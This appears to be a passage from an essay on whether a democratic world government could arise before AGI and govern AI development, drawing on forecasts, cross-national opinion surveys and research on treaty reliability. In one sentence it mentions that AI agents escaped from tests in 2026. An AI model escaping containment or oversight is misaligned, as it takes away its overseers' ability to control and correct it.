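The dates correspond to forecasts and plans for AI. In the *AI 2040* scenario, AI research would become fully automated in 2030 if governments did nothing. In July 2026, forecasters on the website that asked about a world government expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a later median date among experts, 2050, provided AGI arrives this century. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform most professionals in nearly every kind of desk work.

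Even with the slow forecast for AI and the fast one for world government, the chance that the government comes first is about one in ten. If a world government were as likely as not to be a democracy, the chance that a democratic one comes first would be about one in twenty. A treaty that delayed superintelligence until 2040 would help little by itself, raising the chance from 2% to 6% on the optimistic assumption.

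The yearly chance of a world government forming probably isn't constant, because political change tends to come in bursts, and rapid progress in AI could cause one. But the chance would have to be far higher to change the conclusion. It would have to be about 11% a year to make a world government as likely as not by 2032, compared with less than 0.5% if the median wait is 150 years.

The comparison also assumes that AGI ends the race. If developers kept competing for decades after AGI, a world government that formed during that time could still be useful. It would be too late only if the first AGI soon led to a disaster or a decisive strategic advantage.

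### Who wants a world government

Ghassim and Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries to test the common assumption that a world government is impossible because the public would reject it. Together, these countries contain 54% of the world's population. The main surveys ran between 2018 and 2021 in Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

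The researchers randomly assigned each person one description of a world government and asked how strongly they supported or opposed it. One description had no details. In another, people worldwide would be represented through free and fair elections or other forms of participation. In a third, the government would have the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and national governments would handle everything else. Other groups saw a version about the COVID-19 pandemic or a combination.

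| Description | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

Each respondent saw a randomly chosen description, so the differences between rows should reflect the descriptions themselves. When countries are weighted equally, describing the government as democratic adds nearly 20 points, and so does describing its remit as limited, but doing both adds little more than doing either alone. Perhaps both descriptions ease the same worry, that a world government would be a distant power that could do whatever it liked.

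The weighting matters most when the kind of world government isn't specified. Most people then reject the idea if each country counts equally, but support it if each person does. Support tends to be higher in countries that are populous, poor, weak or unfree. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people there hope to gain influence, money or freedom, while people in rich and powerful countries have more to lose.

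A world government that was both democratic and limited had majority support in every country except the United States, where 55% opposed it. About 71% of people in China and 80% in India supported it. US opposition makes the condition of reach harder to meet, since the United States has the leading AI companies and a president who rejects global regulation. Nearly a third of Americans skipped the question, compared with 1% or less in most countries. American opposition depends partly on wording, however, because other surveys have found that most Americans support a "global democracy" or a supranational organisation with binding powers.

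People may also support a world government more readily in a survey than in a real vote. None of the descriptions mentioned taxes or the possibility that a majority abroad could overrule a person's own country. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution for the EU, although both countries had helped found the original community. In Ghassim and Pauli's survey, about two thirds of French participants supported a democratic world government, but most of them supported it only "somewhat". Even strong public support would have limited effect in autocracies, where citizens can't make their rulers give up power.

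### What a world electorate would want from AI

If a democratic world government formed, its AI policy would depend on voters who mostly live far from the leading developers. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, while the United States has about 4%. American and European opinion is therefore a poor guide to what a world majority would want.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%).

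Advanced economies count for much more in the 46% figure than they would in a world election, because they made up most of the countries in the survey but have only about 15% of the world's population. If the 57% applied to everyone else, about 54% of humanity would be willing to trust AI, a narrow majority. This estimate is fragile, because online surveys in poorer countries reach mainly educated people who already use technology. If the true figure in emerging economies were below 52%, there would be no worldwide majority.

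Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *How People Around the World View AI*, also found large differences between countries. Across the 25 countries it covered, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with about half of Americans. A median of 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. In India, 89% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States.

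These results suggest that a world majority would support some regulation of AI, but they don't show whether it would support slower development. Someone who wants rules against fake videos may also want better medical AI as soon as possible. The surveys also came before AI agents escaped from tests in 2026, and those escapes may have made people more cautious.

Voters in poorer countries might care more about access to AI than about how fast it is developed, as their governments already do. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. A world parliament might therefore spend more time on who gets to use AI than on whether to slow it down.

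A world government could restrict new training, as MIRI's draft treaty would, and still give people cheap access to existing safe models. Suppose 35% of voters want slower development, 25% want faster development, and 40% care mostly about access. Either of the first two groups could win a majority by offering access to the third. Slower development would win if voters believed the existing models were good enough, while faster development would win if they thought the best benefits were still to come.

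Voters who want access to AI could also demand new developers. If a region wanted to train its own models instead of depending on American or Chinese ones, its representatives might vote for subsidies, which would increase the number of competing teams. So even if most voters want AI to be safe, it is uncertain whether they would meet the condition on preferences, because they would have to rank safety above other things they want and keep doing so while nothing went wrong.

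### Whether democracies keep their commitments

Supporters of a democratic world government might hope that democracies are at least better at cooperating once they have made a decision. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, argues that elected leaders make more credible promises because voters and parliaments can punish them for breaking their word, but that this also makes it harder for them to change policy quickly. Autocrats can adjust more easily, but their promises are less reliable. Leeds finds that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperate more than mixed pairs do.

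*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) offers another explanation, based on trade. When the economy does badly, voters can't easily tell whether their leaders caused the problem by protecting favoured industries. A trade agreement helps honest leaders reassure voters, because other countries will complain publicly if the leaders break it. Autocrats need this reassurance less, since they are less likely to lose their jobs in bad times. The study finds that countries are more likely to make trade agreements as they become more democratic.

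An AI agreement could work similarly if foreign inspectors told voters when their government was secretly helping a developer to cheat. But violations of a trade agreement usually hurt foreign companies, which notice and complain, while a secret training run hurts nobody until something goes wrong. Democracies may also sign an agreement but not keep it. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) argues that changes of government can make democracies less dependable because new leaders may not share their predecessors' commitments. American withdrawals from arms control treaties fit this argument.

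All this research concerns separate states, so it applies more to the founding of a world government than to what the government would do later. Leeds's finding about mixed pairs is the most discouraging for the founding treaty, because the United States and China are such a pair. Once founded, a democratic world federation could change its AI law after an election, and a developer that expected this might prepare for the next race while obeying the current rules.
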